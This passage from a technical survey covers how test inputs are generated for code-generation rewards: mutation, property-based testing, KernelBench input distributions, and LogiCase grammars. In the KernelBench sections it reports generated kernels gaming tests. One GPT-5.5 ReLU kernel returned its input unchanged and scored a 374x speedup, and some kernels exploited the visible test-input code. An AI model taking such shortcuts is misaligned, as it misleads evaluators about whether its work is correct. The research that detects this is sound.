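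The added tests still change results. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write two solutions for each of 540 HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tasks. Of the 1,080 solutions, 110 (10%) passed the original tests but failed the added ones, not far below GPT-4's 12-point drop in 2023.

However, many of these 110 solutions may not be wrong. Two language models compared the task descriptions with the outputs that the tests expect, and for 68 of the solutions they agreed that the description doesn't determine the expected output. If they are right, only 42 solutions, about 4% of the total, clearly failed the task as described. The other 68 would have failed because their outputs differed from the reference solution's on something the description doesn't specify, and a reward based on these tests would wrongly penalize them, just as it would if the inputs were invalid.

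This evidence is tentative because Dong decided on the ratings after seeing the results, and one of the two raters was the AI agent that ran the study. An earlier paper provides some outside support. It named 12 MBPP tasks as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and 11 of them are among the tasks where Haiku's solutions failed only the added tests. As models make fewer real mistakes, unclear tasks account for a larger share of the remaining failures, and a small score difference between two strong models becomes harder to interpret.

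### Related arguments and large inputs

The mutation rules seem likely to break relations between arguments, though Liu and colleagues don't measure how well the rules handle them. Suppose a function takes a list of names and a list of ages, and the two lists must have the same length. Removing, repeating or inserting an item changes the length of only one list. Replacing an item is the only operation that preserves the relation, so if EvalPlus chooses evenly among the four list operations, three in four mutants are invalid.

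A contract would reject the invalid mutants, but it can't repair them. If a mutation adds a name, the lists match again only after a second mutation adds an age. EvalPlus discards the input before the second mutation, so every valid mutant has lists of the same length as its seed, however many rounds are run. If ChatGPT's seeds have two, three and five names, the suite will never test a list of four names or an empty list. Without a contract, the mismatched lists enter the suite as invalid inputs.

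Other mutation tools have a similar limitation. The fuzzer built into the Go programming language also mutates by type, and it picks one argument at random each time. In a source code comment, its developers suggest considering changes to more than one argument at once. Changing both the names and the ages would help only if the two changes happened to match. Constraint-based tools such as ISLa and Fandango account for the relation while building the input.

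Large inputs are rare for a different reason: EvalPlus picks each parent at random from the whole pool, so most inputs are only a few mutations away from a seed. With 30 seeds and 1,000 valid mutants, the average distance is about 3.6 steps, assuming that EvalPlus accepts every mutant. Each step changes a number by 1 or, for a list, usually adds at most one item, so a seed value of 10 mostly stays between 6 and 14, and a list of 20 items rarely grows past 25. Strings can grow faster because a single step can repeat a long part, but doubling a string four times makes it only 16 times as long. Much larger inputs would have to come from the seeds, but ChatGPT can't write out a list of 100,000 numbers at a reasonable cost.

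HumanEval+ therefore catches few programs that are correct but slow, a weakness it shares with AlphaCode's mutated tests. In the original version, a program failed a test if it ran longer than the greater of 200 milliseconds and four times the reference solution's time. Later versions raised the minimum to one second, and the version that Usami and colleagues used sets it at four seconds. A higher minimum protects correct programs on slow or busy machines, but it also lets more slow programs pass. The limit still catches programs whose running time grows very quickly even on small inputs, such as one that computes the 40th Fibonacci number by plain recursion, which takes over 300 million function calls. In 2024, the EvalPlus team released EvalPerf, a separate set of tasks and inputs for testing other differences in speed.

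## Typed inputs for library functions and tensor operators

EvalPlus's mutation rules cover Python's built-in types, such as numbers, strings and lists. Functions in real software often take other types, such as graph objects or *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. A tensor has a shape, such as 64 rows by 128 columns, and a numeric type, such as 32-bit or 16-bit floating point. Many functions also restrict which arguments can be used together. Matrix multiplication requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows, so adding a column to only the first makes the input invalid.

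### Building inputs from type annotations

Hypothesis, a Python library for *property-based testing*, builds inputs from scratch instead of mutating seeds. The tester states a property that should hold for every valid input, and the library tries random inputs, 100 by default, to find one that violates it. For a code reward, the property would be that the candidate's output equals the reference solution's.

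A *strategy* describes how to draw a value. The function `from_type` turns a type annotation into a strategy, so `from_type(list[int])` draws lists of integers. The function `builds` takes a class, draws a value for each required constructor argument, and calls the constructor. It gets each argument's strategy from its annotation, so it can build objects that contain other objects. The tester can also supply a strategy for an argument by hand. For example, `builds(Booking, guests=integers(1, 6))` makes bookings for one to six guests and fills in the other required arguments by type. But if a booking has a start date and an end date, both are annotated only as `date`, so many of the bookings will end before they start.

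The tester has to write such joint conditions into the strategy. Here is one for two matrices whose inner dimensions match:

```python
@composite
def matrix_pairs(draw):
    m = draw(integers(1, 8))
    k = draw(integers(1, 8))
    n = draw(integers(1, 8))
    a = draw(arrays(float, (m, k), elements=floats(-10, 10)))
    b = draw(arrays(float, (k, n), elements=floats(-10, 10)))
    return a, b
```

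The code draws the dimensions first and uses *k* twice, so every pair is valid. If it drew the two shapes independently, only one pair in eight would match, and only one chain of four matrices in 512. The same method works for the names and ages that EvalPlus could only reject, because a generator can draw one length and then two lists of that length.

When Hypothesis finds a failing input, it *shrinks* it by searching for a simpler input that also fails. Suppose a faulty program overwrites its running total instead of adding to it, so it keeps only the last product of each sum. The first failure might involve a 6×5 and a 5×7 matrix full of long decimals. Hypothesis then reruns `matrix_pairs` with simpler choices, such as smaller dimensions and more zeros, and may end with the row (1, 0) and the column (1, 0), for which the program returns 0 instead of 1. The smaller pairs are also valid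 because the same code generates them. A person can quickly tell from such a small example whether the program or the input is at fault, but shrinking doesn't change the reward, since one failure is enough.

*TENSURE* (2026) applies the idea of shared dimensions to testing compilers for sparse tensors (mostly zeros). It uses *einsum* notation, which gives each dimension a letter, so that "mk,kn→mn" stands for matrix multiplication. The tool generates expressions that satisfy the notation's constraints, then makes small tensors in which each letter has the same size wherever it appears. The paper reports that this generator is far more efficient than a fuzzer that uses an ordinary grammar for the notation.

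### Harnesses for repository functions

Much of the code on GitHub has no type annotations, and even an annotated class may need several setup steps before its objects are usable. *R2E* (Jain, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to construct the test inputs. It turns a function from a GitHub repository into a programming task. The model under evaluation writes its own version of the function, and the test compares that version with the original.

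Graph objects and open connections are hard to store in a text file as pairs of inputs and outputs, so R2E uses an *equivalence test harness*, a program that constructs the arguments, calls both functions and compares the results. To make a graph, the harness can call the repository's own constructor and add edges with its methods. A language model such as GPT-4 writes the harness. Writing it requires knowing how the repository builds its objects, so R2E first traces which other code the function depends on and puts only that code in the prompt.

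R2E selects functions that have a description, connect to other parts of their repository and don't need a GPU. According to the course slides *Repository to Environment* (2024), this left 9,825 functions from 429 repositories. R2E selects the functions before it generates harnesses for them, so 9,825 is an upper limit on the number of usable harnesses.

Jain and colleagues use coverage to judge whether a harness is reliable. Low coverage can expose a harness whose arguments are so poor that the function returns at its first check, but high coverage is weak evidence that a harness catches bugs, as the HumanEval+ results showed. The harness must also compare the two functions correctly. If a function changes its argument in place, for example, the harness must build a fresh copy for each call, or the second function receives an input that the first has already altered. The original function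 serves as the reference solution, so any bugs in it are treated as correct behavior.

For training, R2E's successor, R2E-Gym, uses tests that come with the repository. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on a language model trained with reinforcement learning, describes an environment adapted from R2E-Gym in which the model fixes an issue in a GitHub project. The fix succeeds if the right tests in the project's test suite change from failing to passing. The project's developers have already built valid arguments for these tests, but the inputs are only as varied as the developers made them. If the sandbox fails, the trainers leave the attempt out of the update so that a correct fix isn't counted as wrong.

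### How KernelBench draws its inputs

A *GPU kernel* is a program that runs in many parallel threads on a graphics processor. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, calls a kernel for each operation on a tensor, and a faster kernel can save a lot of money. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) collects 250 tasks that ask a language model to replace PyTorch code with faster kernels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and level 3 has 50 complete model architectures. The PyTorch code is the reference solution.

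Each task includes a function that generates inputs with fixed shapes and random values. For example, one task always multiplies a 256×131,072 matrix by a 131,072×256 matrix, with values drawn from a normal distribution. A kernel passes if its outputs match the reference on five sets of random inputs, within a tolerance that allows for rounding. Unlike in contest problems, the model can read the function that generates the test inputs, because it's part of the task.

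Ouyang and colleagues chose five draws after an experiment with 100 generated kernels. Fifty kernels passed on all five draws, and the same fifty passed on all of a hundred. Another 19 returned wrong values every time, and the rest crashed, failed to compile or returned the wrong shape. No kernel passed some draws and failed others, which shows that five draws are about as good as a hundred from the same distribution. The experiment doesn't show that the distribution is good enough. A single tensor already holds many thousands of random values, so if the first draw doesn't trigger a bug, the next 99 probably won't either.

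The benchmark has also become a training reward. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning on 180 tasks from levels 1 and 2. Its developers added strict rules against cheating by, for example, copying the reference implementation. These rules don't help against a kernel that does the computation itself but gives wrong results on inputs outside the test distribution.

### Bugs that random values hide

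In some tasks the output hardly depends on the input. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples, relu(*x* − 2) and mean(softmax(*x*)). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if the values of *x* lie between 0 and 1, the first result is always zero. Larger inputs would fix this. Softmax turns a list of *n* numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A kernel that skips the calculation and returns 1/*n* is correct for every input, so the only fix is to change the task.

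The research organization METR filtered out or changed such weak tasks before using the benchmark (*Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, 2025). The filters removed 43 tasks, according to *KernelBench v0.1* by the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench. The lab has since repaired many tasks and replaced a few. It also added an option to draw values from several distributions, but the normal distribution remains the default.

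Other bugs stay hidden even when the output varies with the input. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) trace one such bug in a level 2 task. The task computes a convolution (weighted sums of neighbouring values), takes the minimum over 16 channels, adds up each column of 64 minimums, and applies GELU. This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns very negative ones into almost zero. The faulty kernel adds up only half of each column.

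The smallest of 16 random values is nearly always negative, so even half a column sums to between −10 and −4. GELU turns both the half sum and the full sum into almost zero, which hides the error. The difference would exceed KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 only if the half sum were above about −2.7. Biberstein and colleagues simulated 400,000 outputs, and the highest half sum was −3.7.

Smaller inputs would probably expose the bug. If we divide the inputs by 100, the half sums lie between −0.1 and −0.04, ignoring the constant that the convolution adds. GELU isn't flat there, and the two answers differ by roughly 0.02 to 0.04, which is more than the tolerance.

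Biberstein and colleagues' tool, DIRIGO, searches for such inputs with an SMT solver. It picks one position in the output and derives a formula for the value there from each of the two programs. The solver then looks for input values that make the formulas differ. This is practical because a bug of this kind usually affects many output positions, so checking a few is enough. DIRIGO only handles programs whose control flow doesn't depend on tensor values, and it ignores rounding errors.

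They ran it on 6,988 AI-written kernels for level 2 tasks, all of which had passed KernelBench's tests. It found bugs in 600 of them (8.6%) and showed that 1,646 were correct at every output position. The other 4,742 are undecided, so the share of wrong kernels may be higher. However, the kernels come from a single dataset and average about 70 per task. Kernels for the same task may share a mistake, so the 600 faulty kernels may represent far fewer distinct bugs.

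### Changing the values

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the input shapes fixed and tested each kernel on four versions of the values: the originals, and the originals multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and each model wrote five kernels per task. On 35 of the 250 tasks (14%), at least one model produced a kernel that passed the standard test but failed on one of the four versions. Of these 35 tasks, 26 are in level 1.

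Negative values caught the most errors. For a ReLU task, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, which is correct only if no value is negative. The test tensor had 1.6 billion values, all between 0 and 1, so the kernel passed, and KernelBench recorded a speedup of 374 times. The normal distribution used in the original matrix example would have exposed this shortcut, because half its values are negative. The choice of distribution therefore mattered far more than the amount of data. If the reward also depended on speed, the problem would be worse, because an incorrect kernel that skips the work is the fastest in its group.

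Some of the other failures look like unintentional mistakes. One kernel computed a variance by subtracting two numbers that can be nearly equal, which magnifies rounding errors. Its error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when the values were three times as large.

Multiplying by a constant preserves several properties that a task may require. Zeros remain zeros, so a triangular matrix stays triangular, and a symmetric matrix stays symmetric. But it doesn't preserve positive signs or a sum of 1. Zhang and colleagues drop a version if the reference solution crashes or returns infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation), which happened for 2 of the 1,000 combinations of task and version. This check misses some invalid inputs. If a task takes probabilities, tripling them breaks the precondition, yet the reference may still return an ordinary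 number. A correct kernel that relies on the probabilities summing to 1 would then fail.

Zhang and colleagues checked what the four versions had missed by having two language models read the 453 kernels that passed and still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review found that four of them exploited the test inputs. These exploits disappeared once the prompt no longer showed how the inputs were made. Four of 453 is a small share, but the count leaves out any kernel that only one model flagged.

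### Changing the shapes

Zhu and colleagues also criticize KernelBench for never varying tensor shapes or memory layouts. For each level 1 task, they had the model o3-mini look for flaws in three generated kernels and write tests to expose them, then checked the tests by hand. They conclude that the benchmark overestimates the share of correct kernels by 31%.

A kernel that fails on another shape is wrong only if the precondition allows that shape. Ouyang and colleagues write that the input function specifies the exact tensors a kernel has to handle, and programmers often make kernels faster by tailoring them to one shape. By that rule, a test with a different shape is an invalid input, and some of the 31% may be correct kernels. Zhang and colleagues fix the shapes for this reason. They add that some shortcuts apply only at the benchmark's own shape, so a test that varies the shapes but not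 the values would miss them. A trainer who wants kernels that work for all shapes can vary the shapes in the tests, but the task description must then state that requirement.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, holds that a kernel should work on every shape its operator allows. Each operator has a schema that names the shared dimensions, such as *M*, *K* and *N* for matrix multiplication, and lists sizes for each, as `matrix_pairs` does. The sizes include awkward ones such as 1, 3 and 1,025. The tests use 32-bit and 16-bit numbers and compare each result with a 64-bit calculation. They caught all nine kernels in which Sarkar had planted a bug and passed all 15 correct ones.

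A second paper by Sarkar (2026), *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compares seven ways of choosing inputs on 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels. Each kernel ran on eight inputs per method. The percentages are shares of these runs, not of kernels.

| Inputs | Faulty kernels: runs that failed | Correct kernels: runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
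| Mixed sizes, 32-bit only | 74% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, 16-bit only | 74% | 2% |
| Boundary sizes (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, some values NaN, infinite or zero | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed sizes, extreme values | 99% | 94% |

Five of the ten bugs showed up on every input from every method. For example, a GELU that lacks its factor of 0.5 returns twice the correct value. If a benchmark misses such a bug, its tolerance is too loose, and better inputs won't help. The argument for varying the shapes therefore depends on the other five bugs.

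Two of these bugs are in softmax kernels. A kernel processes a row in blocks of fixed size and pads the last block if the row doesn't fill it. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total, so the padding has to be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the total. A kernel that pads with 0 adds 1 to the total for each empty place. With a block size of four, the row 0, 0, 0 then gives shares of 1/4 instead of 1/3. A row of four has no empty places, so its result is correct. Tests with regular sizes never exposed these two bugs, while tests with boundary sizes exposed them in 100% and 62% of runs.

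Under an all-or-nothing reward, a kernel is rejected if it fails a single input. The published figures imply that each of the ten faulty kernels failed at least one of its eight boundary inputs, so this reward would have rejected them all. Small sizes are sometimes worse at exposing a bug, though. One attention kernel lacks a division by √*D*, where *D* is the length of the vectors it compares. The omission makes no difference when *D* is 1, and boundary sizes caught it in only 25% of runs, compared with 50% for mixed sizes.

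The false alarms in the last two rows come mostly from how the outputs are compared. Sarkar's software rejects any kernel that outputs NaN, even if the input contained NaN and the reference also returned it. As a reward, a single extreme-value test would be nearly useless, with a *J* of about 0.05 against 0.78 for a boundary test. Treating two NaNs as equal should remove most of these false alarms, but Sarkar hasn't yet repeated the experiment with that change. He also wrote all ten bugs himself, modelling them on mistakes that language models are known to make, so the percentages don't measure how often real generated kernels would fail.

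### Sample inputs from PyTorch's developers

PyTorch's test suite already has a source of valid inputs for its operators, a collection called OpInfo with an entry for each operator. Each entry lists the numeric types the operator supports and contains a function that produces sample inputs for a given type. For matrix multiplication, the samples include vectors, matrices, stacks of matrices, and a pair of matrices whose inner dimension is 0. People who know the operator chose these cases, so the inputs satisfy the joint conditions and include many of the awkward shapes.

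BackendBench, a project from PyTorch's developers at Meta, runs generated kernels on these samples. Its rationale is that a kernel fit to replace PyTorch's own version is far more likely to be correct. It also uses a second set of operator tests, FACTO, and measures speed on tensor shapes that occur in popular models. Varying the shapes is fair here because the kernel has to replace an operator that accepts them all. BackendBench can't yet check operators with random outputs, for which a direct comparison with the reference makes no sense.

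OpInfo describes single operators, so it has no samples for most of the operator sequences in KernelBench's level 2. Samples for the first operator in a sequence would be valid inputs, but they might not expose a bug. In the GELU example, the convolution accepts any numbers of the right shape, and the bug stays hidden because of the values that reach GELU three steps later.

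## LogiCase: generating inputs from a grammar

A contest problem describes its input line by line in English, for example "the first line contains an integer *n*, and the second line contains *n* integers." A grammar states the same format as exact rules, from which software can generate any number of inputs. *LogiCase* (Sung, Aditi and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to translate the English descriptions into grammars, so that nobody has to write thousands of them by hand.

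### Why a plain grammar gets the length wrong

A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a sequence of text and other symbols. Here is one for a number followed by a list, where ⏎ stands for a line break:

```
INPUT → number ⏎ LIST
LIST  → number
LIST  → number LIST
```

The generator starts with INPUT and replaces symbols until only text is left. Wherever a rule contains "number", it draws a random one. INPUT might become `3 ⏎ LIST`. The first rule for LIST adds the last number, and the second adds a number and leaves another LIST to replace. If the generator uses the second rule twice and then the first, it gets a list of three numbers, as in `3 ⏎ 7 1 4`.

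But nothing in the grammar makes the list stop after three numbers. "Context-free" means that the rules for a symbol apply regardless of what surrounds it, so the 3 on the first line doesn't affect which of the two rules for LIST is chosen. If the generator picks each rule half the time, the list has the right length with probability 1/8 when the first number is 3, and 1/1,024 when it is 10. Most inputs from this grammar therefore have the same fault as AlphaCode's mutants, a stated length that doesn't match the list. A separate rule for every length would fix this, but a limit of 100,000 would take 100,000 rules.

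### Adding counters

Sung and colleagues fix this by attaching a counter to a symbol. Their example is Codeforces problem 1369C. Its input starts with the number of cases, *t*. Each case has a line with two integers *n* and *k*, a line with *n* integers, and a line with *k* integers. In slightly simplified notation, the grammar is:

```
S    → t ⏎ T(t)
T(i) → T(i−1) ⏎ n k ⏎ L(n) ⏎ Z(k)
T(1) → n k ⏎ L(n) ⏎ Z(k)
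L(i) → L(i−1) a        L(1) → a
Z(i) → Z(i−1) b        Z(1) → b
```

The value in parentheses is the counter. It starts at a number that the generator has just drawn, goes down by one each time a rule applies, and selects the final rule when it reaches 1. A full derivation might go like this:

1. The generator draws *t* = 2, so S becomes `2 ⏎ T(2)`.
2. T(2) becomes `T(1) ⏎ n k ⏎ L(n) ⏎ Z(k)`. The part after T(1) is the second case, which the generator leaves for later.
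3. T(1) becomes `n k ⏎ L(n) ⏎ Z(k)`. The generator draws *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, which gives `3 2 ⏎ L(3) ⏎ Z(2)`.
4. L(3) becomes `L(2) a`, then `L(1) a a`, then `a a a`. The generator draws 4, 13 and 7.
5. Z(2) becomes `Z(1) b`, then `b b`. The generator draws 1 and 2.
6. For the second case, the generator draws *n* = 1 and *k* = 1, so L(1) and Z(1) each become a single number, say 5 and 1.

The finished input is:

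```
2
3 2
4 13 7
1 2
1 1
5
1
```

This input is valid partly by luck. In the full Codeforces problem, *n* integers are divided among *k* friends, and the last line of each case states how many each friend gets. Those *k* numbers must add up to *n*, a condition that the paper's excerpt omits and the grammar can't express. If the generator draws them at random from 1 to *n*, two numbers add up to 3 in 2 of 9 possible draws, and three numbers add up to 10 in only 36 of 1,000. A counter controls how many numbers there are, but not their values. Conditions on meaning, such as a fixed sum or a graph without cycles, need the constraint solvers of ISLa and Fandango.

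### From the problem statement to thirty tests

To get training data, Sung and colleagues wrote grammars by hand for 1,500 CodeContests problems. They used 1,200 to train the translator and kept 300 for evaluation. The translator consists of two copies of CodeT5, a small 2021 language model for code. One copy learned to write the grammar and the other the constraints on the variables, such as 1 ≤ *n* ≤ 100,000.

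The two copies work independently and can contradict each other. For one problem, the first copy wrote the variable as `xi`, without a counter, while the second wrote a range for `x_i`. For another, the statement limits an integer to 10⁵ digits, and the second copy produced an English phrase without spaces where the software needs a formula. The paper gives *n* ≤ 10⁵ as the expected formula, but that limits the integer itself instead of its number of digits. With it, a generator would never make an integer of more than six digits, although the problem allows up to 100,000. All of its tests would be valid, so checking validity wouldn't reveal the mistake.

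The generator makes ten long, ten medium and ten short tests by changing the range it draws values from. For a variable that runs from *m* to *m* + *w*, long tests use the whole range, medium tests stop at *m* + log *w*, and short tests stop at *m* + log log *w*. With natural logarithms, a variable between 1 and 100,000 goes up to about 12 in medium tests and 3 in short ones. The generator also tries to replace one short test with a test in which every variable takes its minimum.

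If a long test fails, for example because generating it takes too long, the generator falls back on the medium range and then the short one. That could happen with 1369C. Codeforces allows up to 10,000 cases and values of *n* up to 200,000, but limits the sum of *n* across one input to 200,000. The grammar has no rule for that sum. An input drawn from the full ranges would have, on average, about 5,000 cases of 100,000 numbers each, or half a billion numbers in total. If the generator falls back, its largest "long" test has ten cases of up to 13 numbers each, which even a very slow program finishes almost instantly.

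### Validity and effectiveness

Sung and colleagues call a test *valid* if the hand-written grammar can parse it, meaning the grammar's rules could have produced it. They measure validity in two ways. *Element-based validity* is the share of tests that are valid. *Set-based validity* is 1 for a problem if all its tests are valid, and 0 otherwise.

The *effectiveness* of a test is the share of wrong programs that give a wrong answer on it. *Element-based effectiveness* is the average of this share over a problem's tests. *Set-based effectiveness* is the share of wrong programs that at least one test exposes. Suppose there are four wrong programs, A to D. One test exposes A and B, and another exposes B and C. The element-based effectiveness is 50% and the set-based effectiveness is 75%. If a third test is invalid, both drop to zero.

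Set-based effectiveness is therefore the TNR with a severe penalty for invalid tests. Sung and colleagues don't report a TPR. For each problem, they sampled at most ten wrong programs and used the most common answer among up to ten correct programs as the expected output. They counted a program as wrong if it needed more than twice the original time limit.

The table shows averages over 271 problems, in percent. The first column is the number of problems for which a method produced a usable test set. Problems without one count as zero in the other columns, except the last. The last column is set effectiveness divided by set validity, which gives the average effectiveness for problems whose tests are all valid.

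| Source of tests | Problems | Element validity | Set validity | Element effectiveness | Set effectiveness | Set effectiveness, valid sets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the problem statements | 270 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 31.7 | 39.6 | 40 |
| CodeContests, hidden tests | 208 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 39.9 | 70.9 | 92 |
| CodeContests, mutated tests | 269 | 78.0 | 30.3 | 18.3 | 28.1 | 93 |
| Written directly by Gemini | 271 | 80.2 | 61.3 | 26.6 | 44.2 | 72 |
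| Written directly by ChatGPT | 271 | 91.4 | 79.0 | 37.8 | 63.5 | 80 |
| Token mutation of the examples | 270 | 79.3 | 45.0 | 17.4 | 28.8 | 64 |
| Token mutation of the hidden tests | 208 | 63.7 | 33.6 | 17.6 | 28.2 | 84 |
| Gemini's grammars, prompt with 1 example | 108 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 8.1 | 13.1 | 85 |
| Gemini's grammars, 5 examples | 158 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 24.0 | 39.7 | 89 |
| ChatGPT's grammars, 1 example | 211 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 54.0 | 81 |
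| ChatGPT's grammars, 5 examples | 226 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 37.8 | 65.3 | 84 |
| CodeT5's grammars, 1 candidate | 132 | 19.6 | 18.8 | 10.1 | 15.9 | 84 |
| CodeT5's grammars, 10 candidates | 264 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 83 |
| Hand-written grammars | 271 | 100 | 100 | 52.5 | 83.4 | 83 |

Each row has ten tests per problem, except the first three rows and the token mutation rows, which can have more or fewer. Among the methods that don't need a hand-written grammar or a contest site's hidden tests, CodeT5 with ten candidates does best.

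The last column suggests that its advantage comes mostly from validity. When every test is valid, ten tests from almost any kind of grammar catch 81% to 89% of the wrong programs, and ChatGPT's own tests catch 80%. The problems behind these figures differ from row to row, so small gaps mean little. Token mutation, which replaces 30% of the numbers and words in an existing input with others of the same type, made the examples less effective because more than half of the mutated sets contained an invalid test.

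On average, about 78% of a problem's mutated CodeContests tests fit the hand-written grammar, compared with the 67% of tests that passed Wang and colleagues' validators. Part of the difference may be because validators can also check conditions like the sum in 1369C. Only 30% of the problems had no invalid tests.

### Easy and hard input formats

Sung and colleagues sorted the problems by how complicated their grammars are. An easy grammar has only variables, a normal one has a single part that needs a counter, and a hard one has several. Here is the set effectiveness by group, in percent:

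| Input format | Problems | ChatGPT's own tests | CodeT5's grammars, 10 candidates | Hand-written grammars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 159 | 74.4 | 68.5 | 81.5 |
| Normal | 101 | 47.6 | 65.3 | 85.7 |
| Hard | 11 | 53.6 | 79.1 | 90.0 |

ChatGPT does better on easy formats and the grammars do better on the rest. The evidence for the hard group is weak because it has only 11 problems. The grammars produced only valid tests for ten of them, and ChatGPT did so for seven. The normal group is more convincing, with 77 problems for the grammars and 66 for ChatGPT. Easy formats are more common in the evaluation set than among the 1,200 training problems. If the evaluation set had the same mix of formats as the training set, the grammars would lead by about eight points overall instead of four.

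Mixing short and long tests also catches more wrong programs. With hand-written grammars, ten short tests catch 71% of the wrong programs, ten long tests catch 78%, and ten tests of mixed lengths catch 83%, so short and long tests expose partly different bugs. All thirty tests together catch 88%.

### Choosing among ten candidates

CodeT5's result depends heavily on having ten candidates. With only one, all the tests were valid for 51 of the 271 problems, compared with 220 when there were ten. The candidates come from beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs while the model writes and ends with a ranked list. The software must then pick one grammar and one set of constraints, but the paper doesn't explain how.

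Keeping the first pair on the list that runs probably can't explain the 220 fully valid grammars. With one candidate, 132 problems had a usable grammar, and 81 of these grammars produced at least one invalid test. Under this rule, those 81 problems would keep their faulty grammars, so at most 183 of the 264 usable grammars could be fully valid. Either the wider search also improved the top candidate, or the selection used other information about which candidates were right.

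If that information was the example tests in the problem statement, anyone could use the same method on a new problem. If it was the hand-written grammar, 81% is only the share of problems with a correct pair among the candidates, and nobody could reach that figure without already having the right grammar.

The comparison between the grammars and ChatGPT also depends on which problems are counted. Sung and colleagues dropped 29 of the 300 evaluation problems, six because they had no wrong programs to test and 23 because their inputs were too complex for the researchers' software. ChatGPT could still have written tests for those 23. If the grammars score zero on them, ChatGPT would match the grammars overall with an average effectiveness of about 49% on those problems. It scored 54% on the hard problems that remained.

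Using the same model for both approaches gives a fairer comparison. ChatGPT scored 65.3% when it wrote grammars and 63.5% when it wrote tests directly. The tests it wrote directly included an invalid one for 57 problems, and without a validator a trainer can't tell which. Its grammars produced no usable tests for 45 problems, which is easy to notice, and invalid tests for only 15. CodeT5's grammars scored higher but produced invalid tests for 44 problems. A task with invalid tests harms training more than a missing task does, so ChatGPT's grammars may be the better choice for training.

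All these models are now old. The paper names its two baselines only as ChatGPT 4 and Gemini, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in either format, but grammars would keep their advantage for large inputs.

Newer work on contest problems has mostly moved from grammars to generator programs, which have the same advantage. This work includes the replacement tests that Wang and colleagues made for CodeContests. In *Solvita* (2026), a language model writes the generator in C++ with testlib, a library for making contest tests, and also writes a separate validator. A program can meet conditions that a grammar with counters can't. For 1369C, it could cut a row of *n* items at *k* − 1 random places, so the lengths of the pieces would always add up to *n*.

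### Grammars from a parser's source code

Many library functions read structured text, such as JSON, but have no problem statement that describes the format. The best description may be the code that reads it. A *recursive-descent parser* has one function for each element of the format. For example, the function for a JSON value calls the function for an array when it reads an opening bracket. The parser's structure therefore closely resembles a grammar. *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (Bettscheider and Zeller, 2025) presents Stalagmite, a tool that recovers the grammar from C code without any sample inputs.

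Stalagmite uses *symbolic execution*, which treats every input character as an unknown and works out which characters lead the program down each path. On one successful path, a JSON parser reads an opening bracket, a digit, a comma, two quotation marks and a closing bracket. Stalagmite records which function read each character. The array function read the comma and the closing bracket, and it called the value function for the digit and again for the empty string. Each function becomes a grammar symbol, and the path becomes a rule for an array of values separated by commas. Loops and nested calls would create endless paths, so Stalagmite follows only a few rounds of each and assumes further rounds work the same way. The grammar from this single path can therefore produce `[1,5,8,""]`.

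The first version of a grammar is often too loose. For Tiny-C, a small subset of the C language, the parser accepted only 15.7% of the strings that the grammar produced. The grammar wrongly allowed, for example, a number to the left of an equals sign, as in `5 = 1;`. A repair step replaces parts of a rejected string until the parser accepts it, for example as `a = 1;`. It then narrows the rule responsible, as long as the grammar still covers a collection of known valid inputs. After the repairs, the parser accepted 99.6% of the grammar's strings.

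For seven of nine parsers, Stalagmite's final grammar scored above 99% on both the share of its strings that the parser accepts and the share of valid inputs that the grammar covers. The worst result was for mJS, a parser with over 16,000 lines of code for a subset of JavaScript. It accepted only 65% of the grammar's strings, and the repairs reduced the grammar's coverage of valid inputs from 100% to 84%. The analysis took from under a minute to about 25 hours per parser. Stalagmite can't handle formats that state a length and then supply that many bytes, because its grammars have no counters.

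*Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing* (Gopinath, Mathis and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier tool for Python programs. When a parser rejects an input, the tool records which characters the parser checked for, supplies one of them and tries again, until it has enough accepted inputs to learn a grammar. It takes minutes instead of hours, but only 73% to 78% of the strings from its grammars were valid.

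Scores of this kind can be misleading. The usual method tests about 1,000 random strings and limits how deeply they nest, which favours short ones. Bettscheider (2025) demonstrates this in *Input Grammars in Practice* with a grammar that can generate every possible string but places the rule for arbitrary text ten levels down. The depth limit keeps the test from reaching that rule, so it generates only numbers. Because numbers are valid JSON, the grammar gets a perfect score as a JSON grammar.

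Bettscheider then tested the grammars from five earlier tools with strings built to include every chain of up to *k* connected symbols. The share of valid strings dropped significantly for 22% of the grammars, and the share of valid inputs that the grammars covered dropped significantly for 30%. Bettscheider and Zeller (2026), in *How Good are Input Grammar Miners?*, give the example of Arvada, a tool that learns from sample inputs. 75% of the strings from its Tiny-C grammar were valid for *k* = 1, but only 46% for *k* = 5. Stalagmite's scores were more stable.

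Even a perfect mined grammar describes what the parser accepts, which may be more than the format allows. Stalagmite found a JSON parser that accepts `{1: "foo"}`, although JSON requires keys to be strings. This finding is useful to the parser's developers. But if a trainer uses that parser as the reference solution and its grammar as the source of tests, a model that writes a correct parser will lose its reward because its parser rejects the input.

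### Reversing the probabilities

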